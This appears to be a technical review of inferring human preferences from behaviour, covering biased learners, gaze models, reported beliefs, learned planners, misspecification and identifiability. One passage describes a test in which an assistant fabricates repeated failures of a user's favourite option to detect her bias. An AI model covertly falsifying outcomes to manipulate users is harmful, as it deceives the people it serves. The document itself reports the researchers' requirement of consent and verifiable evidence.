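The user reasons flawlessly, starting with a belief about each option's success rate and updating it by Bayes' rule. She chooses by Thompson sampling. On each round, she draws a random success rate for every option from her current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. She therefore tries uncertain options often at first and less often as she learns.

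Her bias is in what she perceives. In the simplest version, she registers a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v, whatever she believes at the time. To her, option k appears to succeed at the rate

ν_k = uμ_k + v(1 − μ_k)

A user who misses half of her successes but never mistakes a failure for a success (u = 0.5, v = 0) will see two options with true success rates of 0.8 and 0.4 as having rates of 0.4 and 0.2. Biechy and colleagues prove that her choices have exactly the same probabilities as those of an undistorted user whose options really succeed at rates of 0.4 and 0.2, if both users start with the same beliefs.

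The proof goes round by round. Before the first choice, the two users have the same beliefs, so they pick each option with the same probability. If both pick the first option, the distorted user registers a success with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and so does the undistorted user. Each possible record of picks and registered outcomes therefore has the same probability for both users. Users with the same record have the same beliefs, so they also make their next choices with the same probabilities, and the argument repeats for any number of rounds.

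No method of guessing the user's type from her choices can then do better than chance. Biechy and colleagues trained standard classifiers on 10,000 simulated sequences of each type, each up to 800 choices long, and the classifiers were right 50% of the time. The theorem guarantees this result, so it is more a check on the simulation than independent evidence. The theorem assumes that the observer doesn't know how well the options really perform, so an observer who also saw the true outcomes could tell the two types apart.

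In this example the distortion does little harm, since both users come to favour the better option. A different distortion can reverse the options' apparent order. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, the option that succeeds 80% of the time appears to succeed 40% of the time, and the 40% option appears to succeed 60%. The user settles on the worse option, and an assistant that treats her choices as her preferences will keep offering it to her.

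### Making an option fail

Unlike these fixed distortions, confirmation bias depends on what the user already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' model, the more confident she is that an option is good, the more likely she is to register its failures as successes. If she currently estimates its success rate as m, she recognises a failure with probability at most C(1 − m)^p, where C > 0 and p > 1.

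Under mild conditions on her initial beliefs, there is a positive probability that this bias leads her to pick an inferior option for ever, with growing confidence in it. In one simulation with four options, the biased users initially favoured an option that succeeded half the time, although another succeeded 80% of the time. Of 4,000 biased users, 1,824 became stuck on the option they initially favoured. Over 1,000 rounds, biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones by not choosing the best option.

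The observer can use the same stubbornness to test for bias if the assistant can make the user's favourite option fail several times in a row. The user estimates the option's success rate as A/(A + B), where A and B are her tallies of successes and failures. In the main simulation the tallies start at 5 successes and 1 failure, an estimate of 83%. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user's estimate is 5/22, or 23%, which is below her estimates of 33% and 38% for the two alternatives. A biased user who registers all 16 as successes has an estimate of 21/22, or 95%. The unbiased user will usually leave the option and the biased user will almost certainly stay, so one further choice is enough to tell them apart.

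Biechy and colleagues tested how many rounds two protocols need to classify users correctly 95% of the time when both types are equally common. The coercive protocol makes the user keep picking the option while it fails. It needed 16 rounds, far fewer than the 260 within which the theory guarantees success. The other protocol lets the user choose freely and makes the option fail whenever she picks it. It needed 27 rounds, but the average unbiased user experienced fewer than 10 failures because she soon stopped picking the option.

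However, these figures come from an extreme bias. In the main simulation (C = 0.01 and p = 2), the biased user initially recognises about 1 failure in 3,600. The test still works for somewhat weaker biases. When she initially recognises 8% of failures (C = 3), the protocols need 18 and 34 rounds. When she recognises 11% (C = 4), the coercive protocol needs 24 rounds, but the one that lets her choose freely does not reach the target within 600 rounds.

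The only users outside the simulations were copies of a small language model, Qwen3-4B, that the researchers asked to play the user. Even when it was confident, the model reported a success after a failure at most 35% of the time. The gentler protocol had already failed to detect a much more biased user, who misread 89% of failures. If people's distortions are as moderate as the model's, the test may not find them.

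### When forced failures reveal nothing

This test would not detect the user who misses half of her successes, because she never mistakes a failure for a success and so perceives a forced failure exactly as an undistorted user does. Biechy and colleagues prove that when v = 0, no schedule of forced failures can distinguish the two users, whether or not the assistant also controls which options they pick.

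Biechy and colleagues do not analyse forced successes, but their model implies that these could work here. If the assistant turns half of the weaker option's results into successes, regardless of what they would have been, the undistorted user's success rate with that option rises from 0.2 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and she comes to prefer it to the other option, which succeeds at a rate of 0.4. For the distorted user, the true rate rises from 0.4 to 0.7, but she registers only half of the successes, so the rate appears to her to be 0.35 and she stays with the other option. An intervention has to change something whose effect differs between the two explanations, so the observer needs some idea of the bias before choosing an intervention.

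If v is above 0, forced failures affect the two users differently. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would identify the distortion, and whether passive observation could reveal confirmation bias. Their impossibility proof covers only distortions that don't depend on the user's beliefs. A distortion that grows with confidence might produce a pattern of choices that no undistorted user would make.

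Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that these simulations are far from how real people behave. Sixteen failures in a row would annoy most users, and many would give up. Someone who stays might be acting from habit, or might correctly believe that the option is good and the failures are a fluke. Identifying a bias also does not correct it or make anyone better off. The researchers say that systems should never fabricate outcomes, and that tests on people need consent, low stakes and counter-evidence that the person can verify.

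### Agents whose mistakes fade

Mistakes made while learning are easier to handle. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer who watches someone still finding out what she likes, such as a new subscriber to a film service trying several genres. As in the previous model, the observer sees her choices but not the resulting rewards.

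They first assume only that the person being observed is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average loss from not always taking the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find her favourite option by guessing that her last action has a reward of 1 and every other action has a reward of 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, anyone who acted on these guesses would lose at most one unit more in total than she does.

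The observer can't learn much about a subscriber's preferences beyond her favourite genre. If she watches a thriller every night, she has no regrets whether she likes only thrillers or likes every genre equally. No method can tell these cases apart, so in the worst case the error in the estimated rewards never shrinks.

The observer can do better if the learner gradually settles into softmax choice. Suppose a subscriber picks thrillers and comedies equally often for 100 evenings, then picks thrillers 73% of the time, so the true log-odds are 1. After 1,000 evenings, her overall share of thrillers gives an estimate of 0.89, and after 10,000 it gives 0.99. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this averaging works in general if her estimates of the rewards approach the truth fast enough and the observer knows her noise level. They only conjecture similar guarantees for predicting her long-run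 choice probabilities. In tasks with several states, the method recovers only how the values of actions compare within each state, so the ambiguity from potential shaping remains.

The assumption that the user's estimates approach the true success rates fails if she misses half of her successes. Her estimates then settle at 0.4 and 0.2, although the true rates are 0.8 and 0.4. Watching her for longer tells the observer more precisely how good the options seem to her, but doesn't reveal their true success rates.

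### Where people look and how long they take

Eye tracking offers evidence of attention that doesn't depend on the choice itself. The attentional drift-diffusion model, which Ian Krajbich and colleagues introduced in 2010, connects gaze, choices and response times. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, describe how it works for a choice between two snacks. The person gathers noisy evidence about which snack is better until it reaches a threshold for one of them. While she looks at the left snack, the evidence changes at each step by

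d(r_left − θr_right) + noise

Here r_left and r_right are the ratings she gave the snacks beforehand, and d sets the speed. Positive evidence favours the left snack. The factor θ, between 0 and 1, discounts the snack she is not looking at. When she looks right, θ multiplies r_left instead.

Krajbich and colleagues originally estimated θ at 0.3, which discounts the value of the item a person isn't looking at by 70%. If she rates crisps 4 and chocolate 6, the evidence moves towards crisps at a rate of 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 2.2 while she looks at them, and towards chocolate at 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 4.8 while she looks at it. If she spends more than 69% of the time looking at the crisps, the evidence will on average favour them, although she likes chocolate more. An observer who saw only her choices might conclude that she prefers crisps, but could correct for her attention by also recording her eye movements.

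Response times can distinguish people who make the same choices but differ in caution and strength of preference. In the version of the model without gaze, let μ be the average speed at which evidence moves towards the preferred option, and B the distance to the threshold. With the variance of the noise set to 1 per second, the log-odds of choosing the preferred option are 2μB, and the average decision takes (B/μ)tanh(μB) seconds. A person with μ = 0.5 and B = 1 chooses her preferred option 73% of the time, as does a more cautious person with a weaker preference (μ = 0.25 and B = 2). The first person takes 0.9 seconds on average and the second takes 3.7.

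Response times thus separate the strength of a preference from caution, but only if the model of the decision is right. They also measure strength only relative to noise. If the speed, the threshold and the standard deviation of the noise all doubled, neither choices nor response times would change, so the analyst must fix one of them by convention. The analyst must also estimate how much of each response time was spent seeing the snacks and pressing the key.

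### Whether gaze drives choice or follows it

Correcting for attention in this way assumes that looking at a snack makes a person more likely to choose it, but she might instead look at it because she has already chosen it. Zylberberg and colleagues, including Krajbich, tested two predictions of the original model on data from earlier snack experiments.

The model multiplies value by attention, so gaze should matter more when a person likes both snacks. If she scores both snacks 2, switching her gaze moves the rate from 1.4 in favour of one to 1.4 in favour of the other. If she scores both 8, it moves the rate from 5.6 in favour of one to 5.6 in favour of the other. Her last look before choosing should therefore predict her choice better when both scores are high. In four data sets, the link between last look and choice either weakened as the snacks' total value rose or did not change significantly.

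The other prediction is that people contradict their ratings mostly when they have spent a long time looking at the snack they like less, as in the example of the crisps. The extra time people spend looking at the snack they choose should then be greater for contradictory choices than for consistent ones. Zylberberg and colleagues found no significant difference in any of the data sets.

They propose an alternative model in which gaze has no effect on the decision. The person decides, moves her eyes to the chosen snack and then presses the key, which takes longer than moving her eyes. This model explains why people usually choose the snack they looked at last, and why this tendency is no stronger for better snacks. It also correctly predicts that people continue to turn towards the chosen snack just after pressing the key.

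Response times do not distinguish between the two models. People decide faster between two snacks they like a lot than between two they like less, even when the difference in ratings is the same. Both models can explain this, the original by the discount on the unattended snack and the alternative by noise that grows with the snacks' total value.

Tasks in which people must reject a snack also suggest that gaze follows the decision. In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, participants picked the snack they liked in some trials and the one they disliked in others. Zylberberg and colleagues report that, in tasks like this, people look more at the better snack when choosing and more at the worse one when rejecting. An observer who took a long look as a sign of liking would therefore get people's preferences backwards when they were rejecting.

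But the alternative model is incomplete too. In trials where people looked back and forth only once or twice, a longer first look at a snack made them more likely to choose it, which the model does not predict. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* also notes that people are less likely to choose an unpleasant item the longer they look at it. Attention amplifying value would explain this, but it is hard to explain if people simply look at what they have chosen. Zylberberg and colleagues conclude that gaze probably reflects both processes, though a model combining them still failed to fit all the data.

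Experiments that control gaze provide better evidence of cause and effect. In *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*, Le Pelley and Newell (2026) had 217 people choose between a guaranteed number of points and a 50% chance of a larger number. Participants usually had to choose once they had looked at a target option for at least 750 milliseconds and the other for at least 250, at which point both options disappeared. The target was the safe option in some trials and the risky one in others. The software adjusted the amounts until each participant was roughly indifferent between the two options.

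Participants valued a certain 100 points about as highly as a 50% chance of 266 points when the risky option was the target, and as a 50% chance of 283 points when the safe option was the target. They did not look at the target for longer in total, but it was nearly always the last thing they saw. The difference could not have arisen just because their gaze followed their decisions, since the software set the target regardless of what they wanted. An observer who knew only their choices would have mistaken the difference for a change in their attitude to risk.

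The effect is real but small, a 6% difference between the two amounts. Zylberberg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which manipulating attention typically moved choices by 2 to 4 percentage points from an even split, far less than a 70% discount would suggest. An analyst who applied that discount to ordinary gaze records would probably overcorrect. If a person looked at the crisps for a long time because she had decided to have them, the analyst could wrongly infer that she prefers the chocolate.

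### Asking people what they believe

Beliefs have no outward sign as convenient as gaze, but people can report them. Manski recommends asking people for the percentage chance of specific events, such as losing a job within a year, and combining their answers with records of their choices. In the umbrella example, the choices show that pL = 2. If the owner reports a 20% chance of rain, L must be 10. Her answer can even distinguish between explanations that combine different dislikes of rain with correspondingly different beliefs, which her choices from any menu of options could not do.

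Manski also shows how researchers can misinterpret choices without such answers. Suppose young people ignore their own ability when they estimate how much a degree would raise their earnings. A researcher who assumes they take it into account may calculate expected gains that don't predict their choices, and conclude that they don't care about money.

With reported beliefs, the researcher no longer has to assume that people's expectations are correct, only that the reports match the beliefs people act on. Surveys give this weaker assumption some indirect support, because people seem to know something about their own prospects. In an American survey from 1994, working people put their chance of having no health insurance a year later at about 15% on average, and about 14% of a similar sample had none in 1995. Another study found that older people who died within two years had given themselves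 a 45% chance of reaching 75, while those who survived had said 65%.

Other answers were badly wrong. People in the same survey put their chance of being burgled within a year at 16 to 17%, when the actual rate was 3 to 5%. Teenagers aged 15 and 16 gave themselves an average 20% chance of dying before they turned 20, about 50 times the historical rate. Wrong answers can still be useful, because someone who believes that burglary is common may buy an alarm for that reason. But the observer can't tell from the answer alone whether a person believes it or has only picked a number.

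An answer of 50% is particularly hard to interpret, since some people say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. If the umbrella owner says 50% but acts as if the chance were 20%, the observer will conclude that L is 4 instead of 10. Manski suggests letting people give a range. If she answers "20 to 50%", the observer can say only that L is between 4 and 10, but is less likely to be wrong.

Experimenters can also pay people to report their beliefs accurately. Manski describes a 2002 experiment in which Nyarko and Schotter asked players in a two-person game what they expected their opponent to do, and paid them by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which an honest answer earns the most on average. This works well when money is worth the same to the player whatever happens. For the umbrella owner, it could bring back the original problem, because the payment is in effect a bet on the weather.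 If she thinks the chance of rain is 40% but a pound is worth much less to her in the rain, as in account B, she does best by reporting 20%.

Reported beliefs are those people held when they made their choices. Predicting their choices in new circumstances may also require knowing how they would revise those beliefs, and Manski considers belief revision a large subject about which little is known. An observer who has learned that p is 0.2 and L is 10 can predict how often the umbrella owner would carry her umbrella if she came to expect rain half the time, but not whether a new forecasting service would persuade her to expect that.

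## Whether biases can be learned, and what a wrong model costs

Even with interventions and reported beliefs, an observer needs a model of how people turn preferences into actions. In most methods so far, an analyst chooses the form of the bias in advance, such as hyperbolic discounting or a tendency to overlook ice, and uses data only to estimate its size. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can go wrong. A student expects a paper to take two weeks and starts it a month before the deadline, but she has underestimated the work and finishes late. An analyst who explained her behaviour by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late into the night, and a machine might then delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

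### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself. They represented it as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. If the rewards are known, training adjusts the network until its policies match the person's. If the network is already trained, the same procedure can adjust the rewards instead.

Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, both methods need further assumptions. They both assume that a person plans the same way in similar environments, but that alone would not rule out the negated reward function.

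One method therefore learns the planner from tasks whose rewards the researchers know, then holds it fixed and infers the rewards in new tasks. Its normative assumption is that someone has correctly stated what the person wanted in the training tasks, so any failure to get it counts as a mistake. The other method has no known rewards. It first trains the planner network to imitate simulated agents that plan perfectly, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. Its normative assumption is that people come close to getting what they want.

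Shah and colleagues tested both methods on simulated agents in grids of 196 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. They used five kinds of biased agent: one short-sighted, one overconfident and one underconfident about where its moves would take it, and two that discounted hyperbolically, of which only one foresaw its future temptations. They also tested an unbiased agent and a noisy, softmax version of each of the six. For comparison, they trained the same network to assume perfect planning or softmax choice. The table gives the true reward earned by planning perfectly with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

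| Method | Average of all 12 agents | Unbiased agent | Unbiased but noisy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Assume softmax choice | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Learn from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Learn from a near-optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Learn without that start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Assume near-perfect planning, calculated exactly | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

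On average, learning the planner gained 7 to 10 percentage points over the better of the two fixed assumptions. But the network only approximates planning, and in many cases the approximation lost more accuracy than learning gained. An exact calculation that assumed near-perfect planning beat both learning methods for all six agents without noise, including the five biased ones. Bias may matter less in these grids because an agent that eventually settles on the best square shows which square that is, whatever the agent's biases. The exact calculation failed badly for some of the noisy agents, so a wrong assumption about noise did far more damage here than a wrong assumption about bias.

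Removing the near-optimal start almost eliminated the reward but improved predictions. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, the version without the start predicted 72% of the unbiased agent's actions, compared with 64% with it. This supports Christiano's warning that a more accurate model of behaviour is not necessarily a better guide to what someone wants.

Shah and colleagues recommended a middle ground between learning everything and assuming a particular bias. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* is a recent example, in which the analyst lists the features that might attract attention and estimates their weights from data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier methods for learning a person's suboptimality treat her policy as fixed over time. Their method allows the policy to improve, but not to keep a permanent bias. Neither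 paper tests a freely learned planner on people.

### How much error a model can tolerate

A learned model will also contain errors. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, no model of human behaviour will realistically be free of them, except perhaps in very narrow domains. It therefore matters whether a mostly accurate model leads to a mostly accurate reward function.

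Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define when a model is robust to an error. Let f be the planner that the observer assumes and g the one that the person uses. If her true reward function is R*, the observer sees the policy g(R*) and infers some R for which f(R) = g(R*). The assumed planner is robust to the error if every such R is equivalent to R*, whatever R* is. Equivalence can mean that both reward functions have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that f can produce every policy that g produces, and that the observer would infer a reward function equivalent to R* if the person did use f.

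By this definition, a model of flawless choice tolerates no errors. Softmax choice does better, at least in a version where the agent values the future as if she will make no more mistakes. The inferred reward function then has the right optimal policies as long as she takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. Suppose someone likes apples best, then bananas, then cherries, but picks apples 60% of the time, cherries 30% and bananas 10%, because the cherries are at the front. An observer who assumes softmax choice will correctly identify her favourite but rank cherries above bananas. Under the stricter standard, softmax choice tolerates only a wrong noise level, which just multiplies every reward by the same number.

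Neither standard allows for a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that nearly correct values do not guarantee nearly correct results, contrary to what they had presumed a year earlier. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward function will be less than 0.5 from the true one in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

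The gym example shows why. Suppose the patient woman's discount factor is 0.9 but an analyst assumes 0.89. The analyst could take any reward function that fits her behaviour and add a deposit of 890 for joining, a refund of 1,000 for leaving and interest of 110 for each month she stays. With a discount factor of 0.89 these payments cancel out, so the new reward function fits equally well. With her real discount factor, a refund of 1,000 next month is worth 900 now, so the payments amount to a bonus of 10 whenever she chooses to be a member next month. A machine that planned for her using this reward function and the correct discount factor would keep her in the gym permanently. If the analyst reversed the payments, the reward function would fit just as well, but the machine would keep her out permanently.

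Nobody has rewards like these, and an assumption that excludes them can remove most of the problem. If the analyst correctly assumes that leaving and staying out give zero reward, using 0.89 changes the estimated reward for staying a member only from 1 to 1.02, and for joining from −1 to −0.98. Skalse and Abate accept that their results may not apply if the analyst restricts the candidate reward functions without excluding the true one.

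They prove the same result for transition probabilities and illustrate it with a slippery grid. Suppose that when someone steps right on ice, she is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. If she values the straight move at −1 and each diagonal one at 2, stepping right is worth 1 on average, so she tends to do it. An observer who thinks the ground is firm will infer that she likes moving straight right, though she dislikes it.

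Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred preference. A softmax agent chooses A over B 50.25% of the time if A is worth 0.01 more, and 49.75% if it is worth 0.01 less. Skalse and Abate prove that every planner whose policies vary continuously with the reward has this weakness. Here the mistake would lose the agent only 0.01 per choice, but their distance measure does not depend on the scale of the rewards, so the mistake counts as a complete reversal.

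### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, partly because they assume that only one set of reward parameters fits the behaviour best. This assumption serves the same purpose as fixing the rewards for leaving and staying out of the gym. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the assumed and actual choice probabilities, which is zero when the two are equal, and positive otherwise. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

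Even so, a small error in the model can make the inferred preferences badly wrong. Hong and colleagues give an example in which a person chooses a setting between 0 and 1. She prefers low settings but has an irrational liking for a tiny range next to 1. The range is so narrow that her choice probabilities are almost the same as those of a softmax agent with her preferences. If the only recorded choice is 1, the observer will infer that she prefers high settings. Hong and colleagues can construct such a person for any data set with continuous actions, but only by giving her a bias towards exactly the recorded actions.

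They rule out such cases by assuming that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, this means that the fit gets steadily worse as the parameters move away from their best values. They then prove that

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

With unlimited data, the assumed model at the true parameters fits worse than a perfect model by exactly the divergence. The best-fitting parameters can't fit better than a perfect model, so they improve on the true parameters by at most the divergence. If the true parameters are a distance e from the best-fitting ones, they fit worse by at least ce²/2, so e² is at most 2/c times the divergence.

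The concavity assumption can fail in ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is best when an unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A step up is then evidence that the reward lies in one of two separate ranges.

They also derive upper bounds on the divergence that a wrong discount factor or false beliefs about transitions can cause, but these are very loose. For the gym with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is 3.6, while the actual divergence is below 0.0001.

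Their experiments are more encouraging than these limits. In grids and a game about landing a spacecraft, they simulated agents that were short-sighted, misunderstood their environment or were still learning. Smaller divergences went with smaller reward errors. They also recorded 10 people playing the landing game. When the pad was to one side, the players often crashed before reaching it because they did not allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a model to imitate these players and mixed it in increasing proportions with a near-optimal player. The closer this assumed model came to the imitation, the better it estimated where the pad was. But each of these tasks had only one unknown number, so the results are little evidence about problems in which many reward functions fit, and Skalse and Abate object that most real problems are like that.

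### What irrational behaviour can reveal

A biased person can be easier to understand than a rational one if the observer has the right model of the bias. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) explains that a rational agent may behave identically under many reward functions. In one of the paper's grids, a rational agent heads for a reward of 4 whether a nearer reward is worth 0 or 1, so an observer can't tell the two cases apart from its route. An agent that plans only five steps ahead goes to the nearer reward if that reward is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0.

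They found the same effect with a simulated driver merging into traffic, whose reward function was one of four. The observer began by giving each a probability of 25%. It gave the true one a probability of about 50% (a geometric average) after watching a driver who planned three steps ahead, but still 25% after watching one who planned seven.

Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of bias in randomly generated problems. At the most favourable strength they tried for each bias, seven of the eight made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did. The exception was a distorted response to gains and losses. Many other strengths made inference harder, so the results don't show that bias usually helps.

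The benefit depends on a good model. When Chan and colleagues assumed softmax choice for agents with other biases, their inferences about the reward could be worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept the initial probabilities. For example, an agent that plans at most four steps ahead may take a small reward because it can't see a larger one further off. An observer who assumes softmax choice will conclude that the larger reward is not much better.

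The model did not have to be exact, however. Knowing the kind of bias but not its strength was often enough to beat the softmax assumption, and even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness often beat it. These results are much better than the worst-case theorems would suggest, partly because the random problems allowed only 64 reward functions, which left out the extreme ones that make small errors damaging.

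### Mistaking which options a person considered

An observer who ignores limited attention is wrong about which options a person chose among. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye. She never notices a cheaper packet that contains more. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Standard inference similarly treats a driver who overlooks ice as if she had seen it.

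Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing routes across grids that contained lava, and a robot that inferred how much each person minded lava and long journeys. They varied which routes the person considered and which ones the robot assumed the person had considered, then measured how much true reward the robot lost when its assumption was wrong. The median loss was zero for every type of mistake, because the robot usually ended up with an equally good route.

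The worst losses occurred when the robot wrongly thought that the person had considered the best route and also missed some routes she had considered. The mean loss was then 2.06 and the largest 24.7. When the robot missed none of the routes she had considered, the mean was 0.23 and the largest 1.6. Missed routes matter because a person might consider only two bad routes and take the one with slightly less lava. If the robot leaves out the route she rejected and includes several better ones, she appears to have picked the worst route available, and the robot infers that she likes lava and long journeys.

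Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, because it is more likely to include whatever the person rejected. This helps only if the person rejected something. The shopper noticed only one packet, so she rejected nothing, and the robot got her preferences backwards even though its set included that packet.

A robot's mistakes about a person's options can also be harmless on average. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two sets, and the robot is as likely to mistake the first for the second as the reverse. An equal gain from one mistake then offsets any loss from the other. Mistakes about attention are rarely this balanced, because people overlook options far more often than they consider ones that an observer thinks they missed.

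### Testing assumed models against learned ones

Simulations can't show whether it is better to assume human biases or learn them, because researchers choose which biases the simulated agents have. In experiments on people, researchers must know the true reward function to score an inferred one, and if they get it from what people do or say, they are already relying on a model of people's biases. Chan and colleagues give this problem as a reason for using simulations.

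Experimenters could reduce this problem by setting the rewards themselves, for instance by paying participants for points in a game. They could fit an assumed model and a learned one to the same people's play in some games, then use each to infer the rewards in others. They should score each model by how many points a good player would earn by pursuing the rewards it inferred, not by how well it predicts actions. Both models should also plan equally accurately, or the result might reflect the quality of the neural network.

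A learned planner would be a better choice than an assumed model with a few adjustable biases if it outperformed that model when people made mistakes the analyst hadn't listed, and did so with a realistic amount of data. The version that Shah and colleagues trained on known rewards used 7,000 complete policies, far more than one person could supply. If the learned planner needed that much data to outperform the assumed model, the assumed model would be more practical.

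The games would need to differ enough to show whether people keep the same biases from one task to another. Shah and colleagues call it a very strong assumption that they do, because people may have rules of thumb for particular tasks. If biases did not carry over even between games, a planner learned from tasks with known rewards would be a poor guide to tasks where the rewards are unknown. The same would be true of a model that assumed biases measured in the laboratory.

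## Which conclusions survive when preferences stay ambiguous

Several reward functions will usually still fit the behaviour, whether an observer assumes a model of the person or learns one. How much this matters depends on the observer's task, because the reward functions may differ only in ways that don't affect it.

### Matching the ambiguity to the use

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this idea into a test. They treat a source of data as a function f, which takes the true reward function and returns the data it would produce in unlimited quantity. A use is another function, g, which takes a reward function and returns the answer the observer wants. The data are sufficient for the use if, for every pair of reward functions,

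f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In other words, reward functions that the data cannot tell apart must give the same answer.

Suppose the data are a softmax agent's policy and the observer wants the best policy for the same environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions produce the same softmax policy only if they differ by potential shaping, or by moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's average reward. Neither change affects which actions are best, so the data are sufficient to identify the best policy.

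If someone compares pairs of outcomes and never makes a mistake, her answers show only how she ranks them. Knowing that she prefers a good lunch to an average one, and an average one to a poor one, does not show whether she would swap the average lunch for an even chance of the other two. If she makes softmax errors instead, she errs more often between lunches she values similarly, so her error rates show how far apart those values are. Noisy comparisons can therefore be more informative than perfect ones, but only if the noise has the assumed form and the observer has enough data to estimate the error rates.

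A change in the environment is a harder test. The patient gym-goer's behaviour fits two reward functions, one without a deposit and one with a deposit of 9 for joining, a refund of 10 for leaving and interest of 1 a month. The table shows how often she would join under each reward function after various changes to the environment that she knows about.

| Change | Joins, without deposit | Joins, with deposit |
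|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| Members can no longer leave | 57% | 57% |
| Joining earns a bonus of 0.5 | 63% | 63% |
| Joining costs half as much | 63% | 90% |
| Half of all applications fail | 54% | 15% |

In the last row, the predictions diverge because she pays the deposit even when her application fails. If the reward can also depend on the next state, the predictions can diverge without limit. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's transition probabilities have changed, then for any value you choose, some reward function fits the old behaviour and gives the action that average reward in the new environment. For example, if applications never used to fail, her past behaviour contains no evidence of how much she would mind a rejection.

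### Helping is a more demanding use

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes using an inferred reward function to imitate someone from using it to understand their preferences. The function has to represent those preferences correctly to help us understand them, but it can be useful for imitation even if it is wrong.

Helping someone correct a mistake requires this understanding and knowing which part of her behaviour is the mistake. The test that Skalse and colleagues propose extends naturally to decompositions, which pair a reward function with a planner. An observer predicting how many umbrellas will be in the office stand doesn't need to know whether the umbrella owner forgets hers when she is late or means to leave it behind, but an observer deciding whether to remind her does.

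This is a strong objection to the claim that ambiguity rarely matters, but sometimes the observer can still help because the same action is best under every explanation that remains plausible. Under softmax choice, getting wet lowers the umbrella owner's utility by at least 2 whatever she believes about rain, so if she is caught in a downpour without an umbrella, she is better off taking a taxi that lowers her utility by 1.5. The observer must still assume that carrying the umbrella serves her preferences and is not a mistake.

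### Predictions that do not require the reward function

Behaviour in a new situation can be identified even when the reward function is not. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows when this happens. Behaviour is identified if the new situation removes an action or adds a known amount to the reward. It is generally not identified if the new situation changes transition probabilities, changes a cost proportionally, or gives one group the preferences of another.

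In the gym table, halving the cost of joining adds 0.5 to the reward without a deposit but 5 with one. With the deposit, she could then join for 5 and leave for a refund of 10, so she would leave in 68% of her months as a member instead of 8%. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues found a similar effect in a simulated industry. An analyst who wrongly assumed that firms had no fixed costs overestimated both the cost of entry and what a firm could recover on leaving. The analyst's model fitted the firms' past behaviour perfectly, but overestimated how often they would enter and leave under a subsidy that cut entry costs by a given percentage.

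They also re-examined a model of American farmland that had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero. Estimates that used land prices rejected this assumption. The long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns is identified, and the original and corrected models predicted the same response. But the two models predicted changes in opposite directions if replanting crops became more expensive, as it might under a fertiliser tax.

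Even when we can identify a person's behaviour, we may not be able to identify its effect on her welfare. Whether the umbrella owner would be happier if she moved to a rainier town depends on how she feels about rainy days, which we cannot infer from her choices.

van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, identify one kind of value comparison. They use the reward log π(a|s). It differs from the true reward only by potential shaping, which changes the value of every policy by the same amount. The difference in value between any two policies is therefore correct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves the same result. Both proofs require the transition probabilities and discount factor to stay as they were when the agent was observed.

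This seems to show how much a machine could help. If the gym-goer starts as a non-member and follows her own policy, she earns rewards worth 5.5. If a machine made her join at once and never leave, she would earn 8, a gain of 2.5. An observer could calculate this gain without knowing whether there was a deposit.

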